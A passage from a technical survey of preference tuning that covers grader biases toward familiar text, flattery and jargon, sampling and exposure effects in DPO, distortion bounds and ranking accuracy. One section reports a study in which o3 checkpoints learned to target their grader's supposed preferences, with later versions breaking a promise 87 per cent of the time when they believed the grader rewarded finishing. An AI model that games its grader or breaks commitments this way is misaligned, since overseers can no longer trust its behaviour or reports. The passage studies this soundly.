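
Both families' writing became more predictable, almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning. Each family's final model also rated its own family's stories as more familiar at each stage up to DPO, relative to the base model's ratings of the same stories. Part of that increase reflects a general chatbot style, since the other family's tuned model rated largely the same stories as familiar.

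The slopes come from asking each model which of two stories was better. A slope of −0.057 means that the judge is 5.7 percentage points more likely to choose a story if it is one nat per token more predictable than the other. The pairs that OLMo-2 judged differed by 0.40 nats on average, so its base model was about 2.3 points more likely to choose the more predictable story. For OLMo-2's final model, this preference was only about half a point stronger on an average pair, and Zephyr's slopes became more positive. If tuning taught models to reward the kind of text they had learned to write, the slopes should have become clearly more negative.

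Ten prompts leave much uncertainty, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated the largest shift consistent with the data. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. A shift that size is small in absolute terms, but it's as large as the OLMo-2 base judge's entire lean, so tuning might have doubled that lean.

Only the base model's slope was statistically distinguishable from zero among the OLMo-2 models. If these judges prefer predictable stories, at least part of that preference probably came from pretraining. Any such preference is also weaker than the one Zhang and colleagues estimated from human ratings. Their α of 0.57 corresponds to about 14 points per nat when the choice is close to even, roughly twice the slope of OLMo-2's final judge. The comparison is loose because they used ratings of assistant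 responses, while this study used small models' probabilities on stories.

A judge that can't tell good stories from bad would also show little preference for predictable ones, so the researchers first tested whether each judge could tell them apart. They paired 60 stories with copies whose words were in random order. To pass, a judge had to favour the intact story at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model passed when asked which story was better, but only the two base models passed when asked which was more creative. Most of the tuned models mainly picked whichever story came first. Zephyr's fine-tuned model chose the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual".

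The check is easy to pass. When one of the two stories answered a different prompt, the judges preferred the relevant one only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. The main question was also ungrammatical ("The more better response is Response"), although the two fine-tuned judges passed again when the grammar was corrected.

Over training, the judges' other biases changed more than their preference for predictable text. Zephyr's judges increasingly favoured longer stories when asked which story was better, while OLMo-2's increasingly favoured shorter ones. When asked which story was more creative, the final judges in both families were influenced more by display order than their base models were.

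Another problem with the design is that the two stories in a pair always came from different training stages, so the more predictable story usually came from the more heavily trained writer. When the researchers adjusted for stage in the longer stories, the slopes of OLMo-2's later judges changed sign. They therefore claim only that they detected no growth in the preference, and don't claim to know its direction. No judge read stories from its own model family, so the study doesn't test self-preference. All the judges were language models answering a question, so a reward model trained directly on biased labels could still learn a preference for familiar text that these judges didn't.

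### Features that win without being frequent or good

A grader can also reward features that are neither common in the reference model nor useful to the reader, like the empty praise in the earlier example. To isolate such features, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite each response to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A second rewrite then removed the feature, so both versions were rewrites and neither stood out merely for being one.

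For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. On average, adding a feature had a slight negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) and a positive correlation with a reward model's preferences (+0.36).

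How much the models differed from people varied a lot by feature. The models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, but people usually liked the list too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The AI judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, whereas people were split about evenly and the reward models were much closer to people.

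Small imbalances in the comparison data may be one source of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data behind the four reward models, when only one response contained jargon, it won 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model that learns from this to prefer jargon as a rule exaggerates a weak tendency. Jargon may have won in the original data because experts who wrote good answers also used technical terms, whereas the rewritten pairs contained the terms without the expertise.

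Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on comparisons in which the response with the unwanted feature always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the models hadn't been overrating.

Fein and colleagues found a similar overcorrection for length. They gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, erred the other way and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

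All five reward models also penalised uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer cut their accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. On questions they otherwise got right, they preferred a wrong answer 24 to 63 per cent of the time when the user had suggested it. Removing one direction from the model's internal representation reduced the length and uncertainty biases, but couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with those who were right.

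These features can also be linked inside a reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which training a language model to exploit a reward model's bias towards length also made it more sycophantic, and training it to exploit the bias towards sycophancy also made its answers longer. Penalising length alone may therefore lead the language model to exploit a different feature.

None of these experiments measured how likely the rewritten responses were under a reference model. Lists are probably more common in a fine-tuned chatbot's output than in a base model's, so graders that prefer lists could partly be preferring familiar text. Flattery in answer to a plain question is a clearer example of something graders can make common.

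### Learning what the grader wants

A language model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards, whatever that is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

A model that aims to please its grader behaves like one that aims to do what its developers want when the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while in the other these were reversed. Both copies then did a programming task that forced a choice between keeping a promise and finishing the work.

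| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The same method worked on harmless matters of style, such as whether code uses double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the models' tendency to side with one of them changed much less over training.

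The copies differed only in what they had learned about who liked double quotation marks. These marks make code neither better nor worse, so neither quality nor prior frequency can explain why one copy used them more. The o3 run was aimed at capabilities, not preference tuning, and Højmark and colleagues had to plant the beliefs about the grader. But if preference tuning has the same effect, a model could learn that its reward model scores jargon or flattery highly, and then use them on prompts where no grader had rewarded them.

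## Exposure: how the choice of compared responses shapes what is learned

Graders, whether people or models, can judge only the responses they are given. Developers decide which responses to include, how often each one appears and which others it is compared with. These decisions can affect what the tuned model learns even if the graders are unbiased.

### Two meanings of "exposure bias"

In recommender systems, exposure bias is the error of treating every missing click as a rejection, even when the system never showed the user the item. Films that a site rarely shows then look unpopular, even if viewers would have liked them.

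In language model research, "exposure bias" usually means something different from what it means in recommender systems. During ordinary training, a model predicts each token from real text, but in use it continues its own text. One odd word can lead to a passage unlike anything in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Reinforcement learning reduces this mismatch because the model trains on its own responses. But removing the mismatch would not fix a poor choice of responses to compare, which is closer to the problem in recommender systems.

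### Clicked items against random ones

Some recommenders are now language models that read a user's history and write the title of the next film or book to suggest. Developers can tune them with DPO, but DPO needs a rejected title for every preferred one, and a click log records only the titles users chose. Developers often pick the rejected titles at random from the catalogue. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out in *SPRec* what DPO learns from such pairs.

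For users with a given history $x$, let $p(y)$ be the share of winners that are item $y$, and $q(y)$ the share of losers. Winners and losers come from separate draws, so the data contain "A beats B" in proportion to $p(A)\,q(B)$ and "B beats A" in proportion to $p(B)\,q(A)$. The odds that A beats B are therefore

$$\frac{p(A)\,q(B)}{p(B)\,q(A)} = \frac{p(A)/q(A)}{p(B)/q(B)}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model these odds equal $e^{r_A - r_B}$, so each item's score is $\log(p/q)$ plus a constant. Putting this score into the formula for the optimum gives

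$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With random losers, $q$ is the same for every item, so only the click frequency matters. Suppose users clicked film A four times as often as film B. At β = 0.5 the exponent is 2, and tuning multiplies A's advantage over B by 4², or 16. At β = 0.1 the factor is about a million. The result is the same whether A got its extra clicks by being better or by being shown four times as often. The reference model has often learned from the same clicks. If it already suggests A four times as often as B, the tuned model at β = 0.5 will suggest A 64 times as often as B.

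Gao and colleagues tested this on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and Goodreads, a site for book reviews. They sampled 100 items, sorted them into five groups by popularity and tuned a small Llama model to recommend them without any information about the user. Supervised fine-tuning tilted the recommendations slightly towards the most popular group, but after DPO almost all of them came from that group. Without information about a visitor, though, a site's most popular film may well be the best single suggestion.

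The effect was much weaker when the model could see users' histories. The researchers compared a supervised model with two DPO methods that use several random losers per winner, and measured the share of recommendations that went to the three most recommended items. DPO raised this share by about one percentage point on Goodreads, left it nearly unchanged on MovieLens, and lowered it by 4 to 9 points on datasets of music and computer games. The formula may be less harmful here because $p$ is an item's popularity among users with a particular history, which reflects their taste better than overall popularity does.

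SPRec addresses this by taking the losers from the model's own recommendations. In each round, the model recommends an item for each user, trains on the items users clicked, and then trains with DPO to prefer the clicked item to its own recommendation. An item the model recommends too often also appears often as a loser, which raises its $q$ and lowers its score. The researchers ran the same procedure with random losers for comparison.

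| Dataset | Losers | Distinct items among recommendations | Share going to the top three items | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Random | 22% | 22% | 2.9% |
| MovieLens | Model's own | 28% | 15% | 3.9% |
| Goodreads | Random | 14% | 34% | 4.2% |
| Goodreads | Model's own | 21% | 22% | 3.3% |
| Music | Random | 36% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Music | Model's own | 39% | 17% | 1.4% |
| Games | Random | 29% | 25% | 8.6% |
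| Games | Model's own | 29% | 26% | 9.1% |

The hit rate is how often the user's actual next item was among the model's top five. With about 1,000 test cases per dataset, the differences in hit rate could easily be due to chance. The drop in concentration on the first three datasets is much larger.

According to the formula, self-play stops changing the model only when $p/q$ is the same for every item, which means the model recommends items in the same proportions as users clicked them. Self-play can therefore undo the amplification, but it keeps any advantage that A gained in the log by being shown more often.

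Removing that advantage as well requires a record of what each user saw. In the earlier example of two equally good films, the site showed one 9,000 times and the other 1,000 times, and one viewer in ten clicked on each. If the losers are items that users saw and skipped, the first film has 900 wins and 8,100 losses, and the second has 100 wins and 900 losses. Both have the same ratio, so they get the same score. Inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to clicks on rarely shown items, needs similar information.

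### Why a grader's comparisons are different

In preference tuning, a grader usually reads both responses and could pick either. Suppose a share $w$ of all comparisons are between A and B, and graders pick A with probability $P$. The data then contain "A beats B" with frequency $wP$ and "B beats A" with frequency $w(1-P)$, so the odds are

$$\frac{wP}{w(1-P)} = \frac{P}{1-P} = e^{r_A - r_B}$$

The pair's frequency appears in both of its possible outcomes and cancels.

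For example, suppose a common response, a rare response and a third response are all equally good. Graders compare the common one with the third 1,000 times and the rare one with the third 250 times. The common response wins about 500 times and the rare one about 125 times, a ratio of four to one, as with the clicks on the two films. But each also loses about as often as it wins, so both get the same score.

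One set of scores has to fit many pairs at once. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO minimises the total mismatch between predicted and actual choices, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If a single Bradley-Terry model describes all the graders' choices, and the language model can represent its scores, then the true scores fit every pair perfectly and the weights make no difference. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the original derivation of DPO didn't discuss where the compared responses come from. It didn't need to when both conditions hold and there is enough data.

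A response gains no advantage just by appearing often in the comparisons, provided that graders decide the winners, the data are plentiful, the model is flexible enough and the graders share one set of scores. In practice, any of these conditions can fail.

### When the source decides the winner

To reduce grading, developers sometimes automatically label a strong model's response as the winner and a weak model's as the loser. These pairs have the same structure as clicked films paired with random ones. If the strong model writes "it's worth noting" four times as often as the weak one, then, other things being equal, a response with that phrase scores log 4, or about 1.4 points, higher than one without it, even though no grader has judged the phrase.

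The tuned model may still improve, because the strong model's better reasoning also raises the scores of its responses. But the labels do not distinguish the reasoning from the phrase. Comparing responses from two models does not cause this problem if a grader picks each winner, because the weak model's response can then win.

### Too few comparisons

How often a response is compared does not shift its estimated score on average, but fewer comparisons make the estimate noisier. If a response wins about half of $n$ comparisons with opponents whose scores are known, the standard error of its own score is about $2/\sqrt{n}$ points, which is 0.1 points after 400 comparisons and 1 point after four. At β = 0.1, a one-point error changes a response's odds at the optimum by a factor of about 22,000.

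These errors can help a rare response as easily as hurt it. A response that wins its only comparison would get an infinite score, so the standard way of fitting scores penalizes extreme ones. This limits the scores of lucky responses, but it also makes the scores of excellent responses too low when graders have seldom seen them. A reward model can estimate a response's score from similar responses, but this helps little when that whole kind of response is rare.

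### When the model cannot fit every pair

Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which the counts matter even with unlimited data. A model starts out giving three responses equally often, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Its only adjustable parameter can make the second-best response more likely only by making the best one less likely.

If nearly all the comparisons are between the middling response and the worst, DPO moves the parameter to make the middling response win by the right margin, to the detriment of the best response. The parameter moves the other way if nearly all of them are between the best response and the middling one. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

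| Most common comparison | Best response | Middling response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Middling against worst | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| Best against middling | 51% | 19% | 31% |

In the second row, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.8, although every label was correct. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would not have lowered the average, because the model's scores would show that the shift loses more reward than it gains.

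A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so changing the probability of one response always affects others. How much this matters in practice is unclear. AuxDPO, a modified version of DPO, adds an adjustable correction for each response in the training data. When Llama 3.1 8B was tuned on general comparisons, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, rose from 25 per cent to 27 per cent with DPO and to 39 per cent with AuxDPO. The larger gain with AuxDPO doesn't show that uneven pair counts had limited DPO, since the corrections could help in other ways.

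### When graders disagree

A single Bradley-Terry model also fails if graders want different things. Suppose 70 per cent of graders rank three responses A, B, C and the other 30 per cent rank them B, C, A. A then beats each of the others in 70 per cent of comparisons, and B always beats C. No set of three scores reproduces all these rates, so the fitted model gets at least one of them wrong.

The compromise follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each candidate by its average win rate against the others. Building on earlier work about reward models, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proved that with enough data, DPO's implicit rewards put responses in this order. Each response's win rate is averaged over the opponents in the comparison data, so its rank can depend on which opponents the developers sampled.

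In the example, A wins 70 per cent of the time against both B and C, an average of 0.70. B wins 30 per cent of the time against A and always beats C, an average of 0.65, so A ranks first. If the data contain three copies of C, worded slightly differently, A's average is still 0.70, but B's rises to (0.3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.825.

| | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Difference in fitted scores | Result at β = 0.1, if A and B start equally likely |
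|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of C | 0.70 | 0.65 | A ahead by 0.16 | A about 5 times as likely |
| Three copies of C | 0.70 | 0.825 | B ahead by 0.58 | B about 330 times as likely |

The extra copies of C helped B, which every grader prefers to C, but didn't make C the winner. The graders' preferences stayed the same. When developers sample the compared responses from the reference model, the kind of response that model produces most often is also the one that others are most often compared with, so their scores depend on how they fare in that comparison. If the model nearly always answers a question about sleep with a list of tips, a response's score will mostly reflect how many graders prefer it to a list of tips.

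A small change in how often responses are sampled can reverse their ranking. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups of users disagree about two responses. The response that is better on average ranks higher when a third response makes up 2 per cent of the samples, but lower when the third makes up 4 per cent. They also used a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 Americans, which asked how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others would favour each answer, and calculated the Borda ranking. With all answers sampled equally, "not too likely" came first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. A moderate change in the sampling put a different answer first. The comparisons were simulated from the survey, so the preferences were realistic, but no tuned model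 was tested.

Win rates also lose information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose one user gets 4 points of value from a long summary, 1 from a medium one and 0 from a short one. A second user's values for long and short summaries are reversed, and a third gets 1 point from a medium summary and nothing from the others. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 points on average, and medium ones only 1. But medium summaries have the highest average win rate, so DPO favours them. A tuned model could therefore become bland even if its graders did not prefer familiar text.

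### Giving near-copies less weight

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard way of fitting a reward model is sensitive to near-copies of responses, called approximate clones. The paper proposes weighting each response by how different it is from the rest. The method treats each response as a point in space, typically using an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. A response's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other response in the data. A comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

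To illustrate, they place three responses at corners of a square. The two at opposite corners each get a weight of 0.375, and the one between them gets 0.25. Adding a near-copy of one of the opposite-corner responses splits its weight into 0.025 and 0.395, a total of 0.42, which is only slightly more than before. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In the example with A, B and C, A would come first again if the three copies of C shared the weight of one response.

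The researchers also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. A small OpenAI model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, which placed different weight on food, art and romance. An ordinary reward model gave romantic descriptions the highest average score, but after the researchers added near-copies to the data, descriptions about art scored highest. With similarity weights, the averages stayed roughly the same when the researchers added the near-copies.

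Procaccia and colleagues designed this case study to show the problem, using one prompt and simulated annotators, so it provides little evidence of how common such reversals are. Their proofs also assume many comparisons between every pair of responses, but a language model's response often appears in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses first.

Whether near-copies should count less depends on what the scores are for. A developer who wants to know which responses are better than what the model usually writes has a reason to give the usual response more weight. But if the scores are meant to reflect people's preferences among all possible answers, it is a mistake to weight answers by how often the model produces them.

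### How much can disagreement cost?

Researchers on voting measure the cost of relying on comparisons by distortion, which is the best average benefit users could have had divided by the average benefit they actually get. A distortion of 2 means users get half of what was possible. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the worst case for several methods of preference tuning. They assume that each user gets between 0 and 1 units of benefit from a response and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

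$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(s\,(u_A - u_B)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the user's benefit and $s$ is how sharply choices respond to differences in benefit. The paper calls $s$ β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. At $s = 5$, a user who gets the full benefit from one response and none from the other picks the better one 99 per cent of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable when each user supplies only one comparison. Suppose 5 per cent of users get a full unit of benefit from response A and nothing from any other response. The remaining 95 per cent get nothing from A and 0.02 units from each of the others. At $s = 5$, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the few users who love it nearly always choose it and the rest choose almost at random. The comparisons therefore make A look no better than the others, but its average benefit is 0.05, compared with 0.019 for each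 of them. Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $s = 5$ and close to $s/2$ when $s$ is large.

Standard RLHF and DPO can do worse than this. Without a limit on how far the tuned model moves from the reference model, their worst-case distortion is at least about $s$ for large $s$, and at most the square of the unavoidable distortion. With such a limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in $s$.

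For example, let $s$ be 10, and suppose nearly every user gets a full unit of benefit from response C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. One user in 5,000 gets a full unit from B and nothing from the others. If graders compared A and B directly, 73 per cent would choose A. But C appears in the comparison data 25,000 times as often as either of them, so A and B are almost always compared with C. A wins about 22 of every 100,000 such comparisons. B wins about 25, because of the few users who benefit from it, and so gets the higher score.

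This would do no harm if the model could give response C. But suppose the reference model almost never produces C and splits its responses evenly between A and B. The KL limit then lets the tuned model shift between A and B but not switch to C. It shifts to B, which gives users an average of 0.0002 units where A would have given them 0.1, a distortion of about 500.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (including Haghtalab, an author of both papers) replied that the exponential loss isn't inherent in RLHF. They traced it to the mismatch between the source of the compared responses and the reference model. In the example, C was overwhelmingly common in the data but nearly absent from the model. For a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, and over a representative range of penalty strengths, the worst-case distortion is roughly $s$ times $B$, where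 $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the two sources. If no response is more than 1,000 times as common in one source as in the other, $B$ is about 7. When the two sources match, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee.

By this standard, the InstructGPT project was in a fairly good position, since most of its compared responses came from its own fine-tuned models. A developer who tunes a model on old comparisons between other companies' models takes a larger risk. Even when the sources match, the result still depends on sampling. The three copies of C would still reverse the order of A and B if the reference model produced C three times as often. Matching the sources does limit how much such reversals can reduce the average benefit.

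Nash learning from human feedback has a different objective, which avoids the dependence on opponents. The objective is a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats in direct comparisons. In the example with A, B and C, the method chooses A however many copies of C there are, because A beats every other response 70 to 30. Gölz and colleagues proved that its worst-case distortion is the lowest any method can achieve, whatever the source of the comparisons.

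That guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't make Nash learning better every time. B is everyone's first or second choice. If the 70 per cent like B almost as much as A, while the 30 per cent can't stand A, then B benefits users more on average. In that case, the Borda count favoured the better response when there were three copies of C, but only by luck, because the copies carried no information about how strongly anyone felt.

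A model with information about its user doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extended the Nash approach to give the same guarantee to every listed user group at once, even when the groups overlap. The experiment used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. In the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with the new method. Both figures are far below the worst cases in the theory, though choosing among four coffees is much easier than choosing among all possible responses.

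### Responses that nobody compared

Careful weighting of comparisons can't make up for a good response that is missing from the data. If the reference model gives an excellent response once in 10,000 samples, a set of 1,000 samples has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it. Theorists use the term "coverage" for the extent to which the data or the model includes the good responses.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured a model's coverage by the fraction of responses from a good source that are at least $N$ times rarer under the model than in the source. They proved that this fraction largely determines whether best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best one, will succeed. Average skill at predicting text is a less reliable guide. When they trained models on a reasoning task, the models' predictions improved steadily on average,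 but coverage sometimes got worse. A model can improve its average by predicting common responses better while giving too little probability to rare good ones.

When DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, a good response that appears in no pair provides no direct training signal, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes, so the model can learn to favour it only by generalising from other responses. Missing bad responses can also cause problems, because DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the pairs. When training lowers the probability of the losing responses, some of that probability can move to text that no grader has seen. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that DPO therefore has no guarantee of good performance unless the data cover everything the tuned model might produce. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs less coverage, because it samples the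 model's current responses and penalises those to which the reference model assigns low probability. But when it samples a response unlike any in the comparisons, it still has to rely on the reward model's extrapolation from them.

Even full coverage isn't always enough. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, all three responses were equally likely at the start, but DPO still made the best one less likely when some pairs were compared more often than others.

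Developers can improve coverage by collecting new comparisons as the model changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that works in rounds. In each round, the current model writes the responses, graders compare them and DPO updates the model. If the model learns anything in the first round about which responses are good, it samples more good responses in the second, so the second set of comparisons is more informative.

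Fresh sampling can have a large advantage over a fixed dataset. In their analysis, making the error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many comparisons of responses from the original model, but only a few more rounds of new comparisons. This assumes that graders follow a single Bradley-Terry model, that the language model has a simple mathematical form and that every round is large enough. Rounds must be larger when coverage is worse, so the starting model must still produce good responses now and then. In experiments on language models, DPO with fresh responses also did better than DPO on a fixed set.

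Comparing only what the current model tends to write would leave rare responses untested, so some methods explore more deliberately. Brodkey and colleagues pair a response from the current model with one drawn at random from the other candidates. With 100 candidates, their guarantee requires a number of comparisons proportional to 99, compared with 4,950 if they draw every pair at random. Every candidate also has some chance of reaching a grader, which is possible only because the list is fixed in advance.

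## Does tuning make rare but good answers more likely?

A good answer can win its comparisons and still stay rare, because the model may learn little from those comparisons during training. The reversal test checks whether tuning makes the better of two responses more likely than the worse one when the reference model had favored the worse one. Researchers have run versions of this test on ordinary preference tuning, and related tests on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

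### How often tuning reverses an order

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of comparison pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher likelihood. Most of the tuned models it tested scored below 60 per cent on common datasets.

One dataset recorded how the raters split on each pair. The researchers put these splits into the formula for the optimum to calculate how a perfectly trained model would score. This score depends on β, so the table gives the median over a range of β values.

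| Model | Whole response | Ideal | Average per token | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The scores for whole responses are below 50 per cent probably because graders often prefer longer responses, which have lower likelihoods. Averaging per token removes most of this effect, but the scores are still only just above 50 per cent. The ideal figures are probably too high, since they are calculated as if a unanimous vote were near certainty, however few people voted. With more realistic estimates, even a perfectly trained model would leave more pairs in their original order.

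Chen and colleagues tuned three models with DPO on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, which is where developers would normally stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the lead of preferred responses that already ranked higher.

DPO's loss can fall a long way without making the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response more likely by 20 nats, which is only 0.1 nats per token if both responses have 200 tokens. The loss on this pair starts at 0.69, and with β at 0.1, halving it takes a shift of about 9 nats. That shift raises the preferred response's odds against the rejected one by a factor of more than 6,000, but the rejected response is still more likely by about 11 nats. The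 preferred response becomes more likely only when the loss falls below 0.13.

Ranking accuracy is a harsh test, so this result is weaker evidence against the idea that preference tuning learns quality than it looks. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of how good a model is. It compares two particular texts, neither of which the model is likely to write word for word. If tuning makes thousands of other clear answers about sleep slightly more likely, users get better advice even if the model still ranks the two training texts in the same order. The reference model also probably ranked some pairs correctly where a careless rater got them wrong.

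Pushing a model harder to reverse its rankings can make its answers worse. In one of the models, ranking accuracy and the win rate of its answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Similarly, Liu, Liu and Cohan's Mistral model did not give its best answers at the β where it ranked the most pairs correctly.

### Why preferred responses can become less likely

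DPO can reduce its loss while making the preferred response less likely, because the loss depends only on how much the two responses' log-probabilities have changed relative to each other. For example, the loss goes down if the preferred response's log-probability falls from −200 to −210 nats and the rejected response's falls from −200 to −240.

When training lowers the probability of both responses in a comparison, the probability of other responses must rise. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, which have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under the reference model. The data contain only one comparison, in which B beats A. If training lowered A to 0.1 and B to 0.25, B would become more likely than A, as intended, but C, which no grader saw, would rise to 0.65.

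Tuned models nevertheless tend to improve, and the researchers found a likely reason. After they tuned Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, most tokens in the training responses had log-probabilities within 2.5 nats of their original values, but the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10 nats. A fall of that size in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if every other token is as likely as before. But the model can produce a different word at that point and still give much the same answer.

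The outliers may arise because tokens that already have a low probability dominate DPO's updates. If so, DPO could lower the probability of unusual words the most, even in responses that graders preferred. The measurements show how far the probabilities of these tokens fell, but not whether the tokens were good choices.

Im and colleagues propose a variant, N-DPO, that penalises changes in the combined likelihood of the two responses, with each likelihood adjusted for length. They compare it with two older methods, DPO+SFT and DPOP, that directly raise the likelihood of the preferred response. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

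| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |
| DPO+SFT | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPOP | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |

N-DPO also beat DPO on the average of seven tests of knowledge and reasoning for all three models. Both methods that made the preferred responses more likely did worse on AlpacaEval than plain DPO, under which their probability fell. The 4.1 per cent for Llama is so low that something else may have gone wrong in that run.

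*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) found that making preferred responses more likely did not reliably raise the win rates of two Cohere models, and sometimes lowered them. Higher likelihoods were associated with better recall of facts, and slightly lower likelihoods with more varied output. A fall in the likelihood of good training examples is therefore weak evidence that the model has failed to learn from them.

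### Learning the wording or the meaning

It matters more whether tuning also makes good answers outside the training examples more likely. DPO's implicit reward and a separate (explicit) reward model can be trained from the same language model, on the same comparisons, with the same loss. The explicit model scores a response using the language model's internal representation of it, while the implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the response's tokens.

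This small difference can have a large effect. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four handwritten responses of each sort. Both learned to rank those responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit reward models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2 per cent of the time.

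Guessing would give 50 per cent, so training had pushed the implicit rewards in the wrong direction on the paraphrases. The paper attributes this to competition between tokens. If training makes "I agree" more likely after "Yes", it will probably also do so after a similar opening such as "Certainly", which leaves less probability for another natural continuation, "that's right". Training also makes "I disagree" less likely after "No", and so after "Not at all", which leaves more probability for "that's wrong". "Certainly, that's right" therefore loses reward, and "Not at all, that's wrong" gains it.

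The gap was smaller in more realistic tests with six models of up to eight billion parameters, and the explicit reward wasn't always more accurate. The table shows how often each kind of reward ranked a pair correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | The same kind of chat | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
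| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | The same kind of mathematics | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

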